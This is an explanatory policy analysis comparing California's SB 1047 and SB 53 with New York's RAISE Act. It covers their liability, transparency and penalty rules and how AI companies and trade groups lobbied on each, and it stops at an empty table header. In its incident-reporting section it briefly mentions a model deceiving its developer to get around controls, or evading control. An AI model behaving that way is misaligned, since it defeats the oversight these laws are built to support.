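# Industry reactions to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act compared with SB 1047

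## What SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act required

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state bills about the risk that the most powerful AI systems could cause or help cause a catastrophe. They apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the California bills. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

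SB 1047, the first of the three bills, met heavy opposition in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed Google, Meta, OpenAI and various tech trade associations among the bill's opponents. The later bills required less, and some of those opponents came to accept them while others did not. Whether either reaction makes sense depends on how much less the later bills required.

The California legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024, after amendments that month had scaled it back. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener drafted SB 53 around its recommendations. Months of bargaining narrowed the bill further, and the legislature's own analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's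 *SB 53* (2025), called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The RAISE Act passed the New York Senate on 12 June 2025 on a near-unanimous vote, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after the legislature agreed to a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill in return for changes that lawmakers pass later. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 2026 act replaced the whole operative article with one largely copied from SB 53, effective 1 January 2027. The two versions differ enough that a statement about one is often false of the other.

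### The four texts side by side

The table draws on the text of the bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the version that reached Newsom. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is RAISE as passed, and its *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is the rewritten RAISE. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the signed SB 53 in a database of AI laws. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A "safety framework" is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the first RAISE used the term "safety and security protocol".

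| | SB 1047 as sent to Newsom (August 2024) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100m, or fine-tunes one with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10m | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100m (or distilled one from it for more than $5m) and has spent over $100m in total training such models | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost; most duties fall only on large frontier developers | Same as SB 53 |
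| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500m of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits with limited oversight; other harms as grave | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or $1bn of damage, through such a weapon or through crimes a model commits with no meaningful human intervention | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1bn of damage, in one incident involving such a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control | Same as SB 53 |
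| Duty of care | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None; a large frontier developer must follow its own published safety framework | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | Yes | No | No; but a large frontier developer may not operate in New York without a disclosure statement on file |
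| Shutdown capability | Yes, before training begins | No | No | No |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, and unpaid advisers who work on risk | None | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
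| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% for later violations, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat; damages on top | $10m, then $30m | $1m per violation; large frontier developers only | $1m, then $3m; large frontier developers only. $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

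Published summaries of RAISE contradict each other on audits. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* listed third-party audits among the bill's main demands, but the passed text doesn't require them. The closest requirement is to record safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to replicate them. The confusion arose because the bill as introduced required outside auditors and an amendment removed that requirement before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The introduced version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* also had a section on protections for employee whistleblowers that is missing from the passed version. SB 53 also included an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, that was later cut. Illinois took up audits again in 2026.

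The deadlines in the table are less comparable than they look because the texts define an incident differently. If someone stole a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the theft clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE gave the developer 72 hours to report it, even if nobody had been harmed. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE, the theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The only near miss those two laws cover is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

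### What "liability" meant in SB 1047

Liability is legal responsibility to pay, or to face a penalty, for harm that a model causes or helps to cause. SB 1047 did not make developers liable for everything people did with their models.

SB 1047 required a developer to secure its model against theft, build a way to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, test for dangerous capabilities, and take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (section 22603). The Attorney General could sue over a violation of these duties (section 22606), but had to prove that the developer had violated one. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how seriously it had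 investigated the risks. A developer that did all of this well would have owed nothing under the bill, even if its model had caused a disaster.

Lawyers call this liability for fault, as opposed to strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Commenting on an earlier draft of SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI argued that AI labs should be liable for a catastrophe even if the Attorney General could not prove that their safety plan fell short, because otherwise they would concentrate on formal compliance. The wording of the standard changed after that draft, but the criticism still applies because liability under the final bill still depended on the developer's precautions.

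If a violation of SB 1047 had killed or injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the court could impose a fine of up to 10% of what the model's training compute cost, and up to 30% for a later violation. The harm did not have to be a "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophic harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The text limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat but put no such limit on injunctions, so the state could have sued over a missing shutdown capability before any harm or imminent threat arose. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* read the amended bill too narrowly when it described the Attorney General's power to sue as tied to critical harm.

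Much of this overlapped with existing law. Under negligence law, people who fail to take reasonable care and so cause foreseeable harm must pay damages to those they injure, and AI developers are not exempt. Brookings concluded that SB 1047 mostly clarified what reasonable care means for frontier models and added little that was new. This seems right about the standard of care, but a negligence suit normally requires that someone has already been injured. SB 1047 would have added a public enforcer able to act earlier, with fines that grew with the training budget. Other provisions would have made these cases easier to win. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model, they could not have used contracts to shift liability under the bill onto customers, and courts could have disregarded corporate structures that a company had set up to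 avoid paying.

SB 53 has none of this, and it leaves negligence law unchanged. Its section 5(c) preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* says that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", but someone injured by a frontier model in California can still sue its developer on the same grounds as before. They may even have a slightly better case, since a published safety framework that the developer ignored looks like good evidence of carelessness, though the act leaves it to the courts to decide how much that counts. Both versions of RAISE also preserve existing remedies, but they rule out private lawsuits under the act itself and let a developer argue that somebody else was responsible.

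### How far the later texts moved from liability to transparency

SB 53 mostly consists of transparency requirements, which are duties to publish or report something, with penalties for failing to do so or for false statements. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, secures model weights and manages risks from its own internal use of its models. It must also release a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law sets no standard for how good any of this must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk.

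SB 53's only real constraint on conduct is that a developer must comply with its own framework. A company that promises to hold back any model above some danger threshold, and then releases one anyway, faces a fine. But it may change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is nearly the reverse of SB 1047's system of fines. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for a missing document even if nobody was harmed, yet owe nothing after a catastrophe if it told the truth, reported on time and kept to its framework.

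Under the RAISE Act as passed, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act also required "appropriate safeguards" against that risk. Both rules were in a section headed "Transparency requirements", but publishing a candid document would not have satisfied either of them. The move from SB 1047 to the later bills is often described as one from liability to transparency, which does not fit RAISE as passed. It is a fair description of SB 1047 and SB 53, although SB 1047 also had plenty of publication duties.

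RAISE as passed was harsher than SB 1047 in one respect, because its fines did not depend on any harm or imminent threat. A release that created an unreasonable risk was enough. The bill did not define "unreasonable", which could understandably worry a company's lawyers. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

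The clearest difference between the bills is probably whether the state could stop a release. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would have banned unreasonably risky releases and allowed injunctions, so an Attorney General could have asked a judge to block a launch. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE contains the ban, and under both, the Attorney General's remedy when a developer breaks the safety rules is a fine. The amended RAISE does forbid a large frontier developer to operate in New York without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details rather than whether the model is dangerous.

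For a large company, SB 1047 was the strictest of the bills, followed by RAISE as passed. Only SB 1047 required audits and a shutdown capability. Its maximum fine for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the training run. It covered models trained from scratch only if training cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for those models was always above the $10 million limit in RAISE as passed. For a $1 billion training run, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047 and $10 million under RAISE as passed. It is $1 million under both SB 53 and the current RAISE Act.

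The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 are similar to each other and much less strict than SB 1047. The amended RAISE Act is slightly stricter than SB 53. It has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. It also makes large frontier developers fund the office that oversees them, and it lets that office write rules, which could include further reporting duties. Developers' frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas SB 53 requires only a description. However, the New York law lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

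### One developer under each text

That order holds for a company with large revenues, but it changes for others. One example is a hypothetical start-up that has spent $200 million on computing to train a single model, using more than 10^26 operations, and has no revenue yet. It also has no rich parent company, which matters because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count affiliates' revenue.

SB 1047 would have fully covered the start-up despite its lack of revenue, because the test was the cost of training. The start-up would have needed a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training began, then yearly audits, and it could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat, the start-up could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, plus damages.

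RAISE as passed would also have covered the start-up as a "large developer". The start-up would not have faced the audits or the shutdown rule, but it would have been subject to the release ban and to fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Under SB 53 this start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to produce a safety framework or summarize risk assessments. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish whistleblowers, who can sue if it does. But the section that creates the $1 million fine covers only large frontier developers, so the start-up faces no civil penalty under it.

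The amended RAISE Act produces almost the same result. The start-up publishes the same short report and has 72 hours to report an incident. It has no whistleblower duties and does not have to file a disclosure statement, and the fines again do not apply to it.

If the $200 million had instead gone on four separate models at $50 million each, which becomes more realistic for frontier models as computing gets cheaper, SB 1047 and the first RAISE would not have applied, because each required a single model that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 and the amended RAISE would still apply if any of the four passed 10^26 operations, and they would apply in full if the company had $600 million in revenue. These lighter laws therefore cover some developers that SB 1047 would not have, but their heavier duties, and all of their fines for breaking the safety rules, fall on companies that already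 have substantial revenue. An opponent of SB 1047 who was worried about start-ups with large computing bills and no income had much less to object to in SB 53 or the amended RAISE.

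## Industry positions on SB 1047 in 2024

Companies and trade groups that lobby on a California bill can support it, oppose it, or make their position conditional on specific changes ("support if amended" or "oppose unless amended"). Some instead send lawmakers a letter of "concerns" without taking a side. In summer 2024, an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis of SB 1047 listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having concerns and IBM as opposed outright, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. No large technology company had publicly backed the bill.

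### Venture capital and start-ups

The start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill in a June letter signed by more than 140 founders. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, told Politico that the letter represented the voice of "Little Tech" (*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) reproduced a passage in which Y Combinator argued that whoever misuses a model should be responsible for the misuse, because developers can't predict every application. Y Combinator added that the bill's perjury clause meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

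The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for venture investors, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August. NVCA (2024) argued that compliance would burden small teams most and that start-ups would move to other states, reducing California's tax revenue. It also called for uniform national rules. But NVCA seems to have used an old draft of the bill. It criticised a clause that would have made developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, while a16z, writing four days earlier, quoted the current text, which set a different standard. NVCA's opening complaint also matches, almost word for word, a coalition letter posted in June by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, so the number of opposition letters overstates how many groups had assessed the bill independently.

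Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm usually called a16z, campaigned hardest. It launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Its most detailed argument is the letter that a16z (2024) sent Wiener on 2 August, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Seven of the objections in it concern particular clauses, which lawmakers could have rewritten:

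1. The thresholds would catch start-ups. Several companies that a16z funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, the rule on fine-tuned models had no cost test, and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change the definition of a covered model from 2027.
2. Developers would have to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, so officers making uncertain judgements could face criminal charges for leaving something out.
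3. The bill would create new civil liability. It provided for heavy fines, court-ordered shutdown or deletion of a model, and audits for which no agreed standards existed. Rivals might also obtain confidential reports through public records requests.
4. Key terms were vague, including "artificial intelligence" and the "reasonable assurance" that a safety protocol had to provide.
5. Developers would have to build a "kill switch" before training, when they couldn't yet know whether the bill would cover the model, and hackers could exploit the switch.
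6. Open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models, would get no real protection, and courts might hold an advisory committee's guidelines against them.
7. Nothing in the text tied the duties to doing business in California, although courts presume that a state's laws stop at its border.

The other three would apply, to varying degrees, to any state rule on how companies build models:

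8. American law has generally left technology developers alone until they offer a product to consumers. a16z credited the country's success partly to that freedom, and warned that developers would leave a state that ended it.
9. The US Constitution limits how far a state may burden interstate commerce for the sake of local benefits, and a16z put the benefits to California at "essentially nil".
10. Existing law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, so the state should punish bad conduct instead of regulating the technology.

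The commerce argument weakens as compliance costs fall, because courts weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. The objection to regulating developers before release does not weaken with lower costs, and no amendment to SB 1047 could have answered it. It applies equally to a federal rule on developers, which would break with the same tradition, so it isn't really an argument about state regulation.

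The evidence for the first objection is thin. The bill's test was the cost of training a single model, but a16z cited the total that start-ups had raised. a16z also said that at least three existing models were above the threshold and predicted that the number covered would at least triple within a year. But it counted models whose entire training had used more than 3×10^25 operations, which was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The threshold for training a model from scratch was 10^26, and according to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it.

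### Wiener's replies

Wiener had answered both firms in a public letter on 1 July, and a16z's letter was its reply to him. Wiener (2024) called the jail claim "categorically false". Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would have committed no crime. He was right about Y Combinator's wording. a16z made the point more carefully, arguing that officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise statements about risk. It also argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certifications less informative. That is a reasonable complaint about how the clause would work in practice, but it doesn't show that developers could be jailed for failing to predict a misuse.

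Wiener said that the bill didn't apply to start-ups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. This was an oversimplification, because the bill made no exception for start-ups that spent that much, though very few could have. The journalist Garrison Lovely asked why a company able to afford such a model couldn't afford basic safety practices. Lovely (2024) also pointed out in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that a16z, the self-described champion of little tech, had invested in OpenAI and Facebook.

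Wiener's case was weaker on liability, where he seems to have described his own bill as milder than it was. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had failed to take the required safety steps and a catastrophe then occurred. Three weeks later, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as letting the state seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it was offering to support an amended version, and the August amendments narrowed this power.

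He also pointed out that developers could already be sued for negligence. a16z replied that software contracts usually block negligence claims for "pure economic loss". That is true for a customer who loses money when a product fails, but it is much less relevant to a bill about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, where most victims would not have signed the contract.

Wiener answered concerns about companies leaving California by saying that moving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. a16z said the text contained no such condition. If a16z was right, adding one line to the bill would have fixed the problem.

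Open source was the issue on which the two sides came closest to disagreeing about the bill's wording. Wiener said he had amended the bill to make clear that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. a16z replied that the bill's definition made this exception only for derivatives (copies and modified versions), so the original model was still covered no matter who controlled it.

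Wiener also complained about the process. He had published an outline in September 2023 and approached Y Combinator that year, yet neither Y Combinator nor a16z had sent him detailed proposals to improve the bill. But Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, said in a Q&A published by the firm that founders and investors felt "blindsided".

### The developers before August

Meta, whose Llama models people had downloaded more than 300 million times, objected mainly to the bill's effect on open source. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would hold developers to standards nobody had written yet and that its demands on open-source developers were "unrealistic", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they feared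 being held responsible for everything other people did with them, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported.

Meta's complaint about missing standards had a partial answer by the end of the summer. House Democrats who opposed the bill had claimed it would make developers follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, hadn't yet written. *Setting the Record Straight*, a defence of the bill, replied that the bill didn't require developers to follow NIST's guidance and that NIST had published some in July. But this guidance was a draft, and Meta could fairly have said that nobody yet knew which tests worked.

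Google told lawmakers in a letter quoted by The Markup that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Its formal position was milder: "oppose unless amended". Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, but one of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and would prefer a national law. IBM went further than both companies and registered full opposition. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI development, had raised concerns in May about the burden on open-source models.

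Some open-source groups were more conciliatory. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development but thought the bill had "significant room to be improved". They asked for changes to protect open-source developers and did not call for the bill's defeat.

Anthropic's letter of 23 July, marked "support if amended", was the most detailed proposal from any developer. Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core" and cut most of the rest. The core was that frontier developers should have a safety protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. Under Anthropic's amendments, the state would not decide what a protocol contained, and could act before any harm only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic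 risk. If a catastrophe happened and a weak protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

That last proposal separated Anthropic from nearly all of the bill's critics. Y Combinator wanted only the person who misused a model to be liable. Anthropic argued that courts shouldn't blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker can't realistically prevent them, but that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse. Anthropic's changes would have made SB 1047 require much less of developers before a disaster while keeping the threat of liability afterwards. It promised to support the bill only if lawmakers made every change it had listed.

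### What the August amendments changed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments settled several objections to particular clauses but left others largely unresolved.

| Objection | Raised by | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for perjury | Y Combinator, a16z, NVCA, Anthropic | Dropped |
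| A new Frontier Model Division | a16z, Anthropic | Abolished, but the state's Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Fines before any harm | Anthropic | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions still available earlier |
| "Reasonable assurance" too vague | a16z | Replaced by "reasonable care" |
| No cost test for fine-tuned models | a16z, Anthropic | Covered only above $10 million |
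| Compulsory audits without agreed standards | a16z | Kept; the state agency could set binding requirements for auditors |
| Shutdown capability | a16z | Kept |
| Cloud companies' duty to check customers' identities | Anthropic | Kept |
| 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Anthropic | Kept |
| Responsibility for other people's misuse | Y Combinator, Meta | Kept, where the developer had failed to take reasonable care |

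The amendments also gave courts a reason to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, as Anthropic had asked. They did not address the objection that states should not regulate model development at all, which legislators could have met only by abandoning the bill.

Anthropic's position moved the furthest. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version of the bill fell about halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. It expected compliance costs to be manageable for companies like itself. It still worried about injunctions before any harm occurred and about how the state would use its power over auditors, and it listed the customer checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower rules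 as unresolved. The letter did not formally endorse the bill, which was consistent with Anthropic's offer in July, because lawmakers hadn't made all of its changes.

OpenAI, by contrast, publicly opposed the bill. It took no public position until mid-August, when a spokeswoman spoke against it in the *New York Times*. The company followed with a letter marked "oppose" on 21 August, the same day as Amodei's letter. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. This is the patchwork argument, that differing state rules burden companies and that Congress should set one standard. OpenAI accepted that states could legislate on deepfakes, hiring bias and data centres.

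Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the new Board of Frontier Models, but objected to a state being in charge of them, not to what developers would have to do. The amendments therefore did not address OpenAI's objection, which would have applied to any state frontier safety law. The federal bills that OpenAI endorsed were not equivalent to SB 1047. OpenAI said they would support a federal AI safety institute, give researchers access to computing and pay for AI education.

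Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training its own large models, posted on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, though he admitted it was a tough call. He had not previously opposed the bill, but his post meant that the developers were publicly split, as reflected in the headline of a news item reposted by the R Street Institute, *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*.

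There is no sign that any opponent withdrew because of the amendments. In late August, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint still named Google and Meta among the companies with concerns. The AI Alliance repeated its concerns about open source while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Several trade associations acknowledged the changes but still opposed the bill.

### The trade associations

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 1047 since at least March 2024, when the bill would have required developers to determine that a model was safe before starting to train it. In a letter of 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that AI safety was a federal matter and that a state law would further fragment regulation. It still argued this in August, after lawmakers had dropped much of the March version. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to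 Assembly members before their final vote, conceded that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training but said that most of the coalition's core concerns remained.

After the bill passed, the coalition asked Newsom to veto it. Fourteen groups signed the letter of 6 September, including NVCA, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Some of their complaints were about provisions still in the bill, such as the shutdown capability and the customer checks. But they misstated the bill's liability standard, comparing a developer to an engine maker who would be "automatically liable" if somebody else put a defect-free engine in a dangerous car. The amended bill made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, a standard the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) quoted later in the same letter.

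They made a better, related argument when they asked whether it could ever be "reasonable" to release a model if its developer couldn't rule out that somebody would later modify it into something catastrophic. The bill left this to the courts, which created serious uncertainty for companies that release their models openly and can't take them back.

The coalition also told Newsom that there was "no fixing this bill", but said it would support an executive order or a "bill next year", perhaps one built on the new federal safety standards. The Chamber and its allies were less absolute than OpenAI, since they argued for federal leadership but were open to some kind of California law.

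Another group of eight organisations, including NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, raised an objection that no amendment could meet. NetChoice (2024) credited Wiener's side with adopting changes in good faith, but said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". It called the harms in the bill theoretical. It also complained that the cost threshold depended on average market prices for cloud computing, which would be hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill "as drafted" in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that it was premature, duplicated federal work and could discourage small businesses from using open-source models.

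These letters are weak evidence of what any one member company thought. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta all belonged to TechNet, according to Lovely. TechNet signed the veto request on 6 September, sixteen days after Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. An association can take a position that some members reject or never discussed. It can also oppose a bill on behalf of members who don't want to do so under their own names. Without a company's own letter or a statement from its staff, membership doesn't show which of these happened, so belonging to TechNet is not enough to count Apple or Amazon, in particular, as an opponent of SB 1047.

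### Newsom's veto

The industry had reason to hope that Newsom would side with it. At a symposium in May, he warned against over-regulating AI and chasing "a shiny object", and the Chamber's coalition quoted the remark in its veto request. The Markup reported that he then said, "At the same time we have an obligation to lead", which the coalition left out.

Newsom's main objection in his veto message of 29 September was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but might impose none on a small one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

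The Chamber's coalition had made much the same criticism of the size threshold as Newsom, calling it both too broad and too narrow. But this criticism is hard to reconcile with the start-ups' case against the bill. Y Combinator and a16z had complained that SB 1047 would reach small companies. A law that addressed Newsom's worry about small models would reach far more small companies, since those are the models they can afford to build.

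Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument for a veto, that California should leave the matter to Congress. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, and said that safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors were necessary. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress failed to act, as long as it was based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

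## Who changed position on SB 53 in 2025

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, so after the veto he commissioned a report on how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the working group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. The group did not endorse any particular bill. Supporters of SB 53 summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would keep choosing their own safety measures but would have to disclose enough for outsiders to check them.

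The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report at length when it analysed SB 53 in September. The working group wanted developers to disclose their models' risks and how they were addressing those risks. It drew a lesson from tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It also proposed mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that violates company policy but not the law.

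Other parts of the report were useful to the bill's critics. The group told lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. It also cautioned against using a developer's size to decide whom a law covers, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a risky model and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

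The Senate had passed SB 53 37–0 on 28 May, before the report came out, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Amendments on 8 July added the provisions on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports, so the unanimous vote isn't evidence that senators backed them.

On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made the bill stricter by proposing yearly third-party audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats, and a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its model down. It also exempted smaller companies by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million. Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in support of this version on 7 August.

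### What industry asked for and got

Lawmakers cut the bill back on 5 September "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis. Many of the cuts match requests that trade associations made over the summer. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet wrote as a coalition, while the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) sent separate letters.

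| Request | Who made it | Bill after 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Remove third-party audits | BSA, CTA | Removed |
| Stop the Attorney General from redefining who is covered | CalChamber coalition | Power removed; the Department of Technology advises the legislature instead |
| Narrow the definition of catastrophic risk | CalChamber coalition, BSA, CTA | Narrowed, with exemptions for publicly available information and lawful federal activity |
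| Require less detail in published documents | CalChamber coalition | Largely granted; developers can put the transparency report in a model card, the document that many already publish with a new model |
| Leave inconsequential access to model weights out of incident reports | BSA | Granted; unauthorised access counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| Punish false statements only if intentional or reckless | CalChamber coalition | Partly granted; statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt |
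| Make the 15-day reporting deadline more flexible | CalChamber coalition | Deadline kept, but developers may amend a report later |
| Allow 60 days to fix a violation | CalChamber coalition | Not granted |
| Cover risky models whatever the developer's size | CalChamber coalition | Not granted; the revenue threshold rose to $500 million |

Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The 8 July text had specified no amount, and the CalChamber coalition asked in its letter that month for time to fix violations, not for a lower fine. After the cut, the coalition still objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". That objection was misleading because $1 million is the most a court can impose, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

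Some amendments went further than the objections behind them required. BSA had reasonably complained that a developer would have to report an employee who gained access to model weights through a clerical error and changed nothing. Lawmakers could have exempted only accidents, but they also exempted deliberate thefts that hurt nobody. The CalChamber coalition had objected to calling contractors "employees" in the whistleblower section and suggested "covered person", which would still have protected them. Lawmakers instead removed contractors entirely, leaving outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection under the bill.

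At least one change broadened the bill. The July text set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, but by 21 August, when BSA quoted the bill, the threshold had fallen to 50.

The September cuts also moved the bill away from the working group's advice in places. Without the audits, the bill followed the group's recommendation of independent evaluation less closely, and a higher revenue threshold made developer size matter more. Senator Scott Wiener's office still presented the bill as enacting the group's recommendations. On 24 September, Encode (2025) and its allies wrote to Newsom in favour of the reduced bill.

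### Where the developers stood

The table compares positions on the two bills. "None registered" means the organisation was not listed as a supporter or opponent in the committee's September analysis.

| Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
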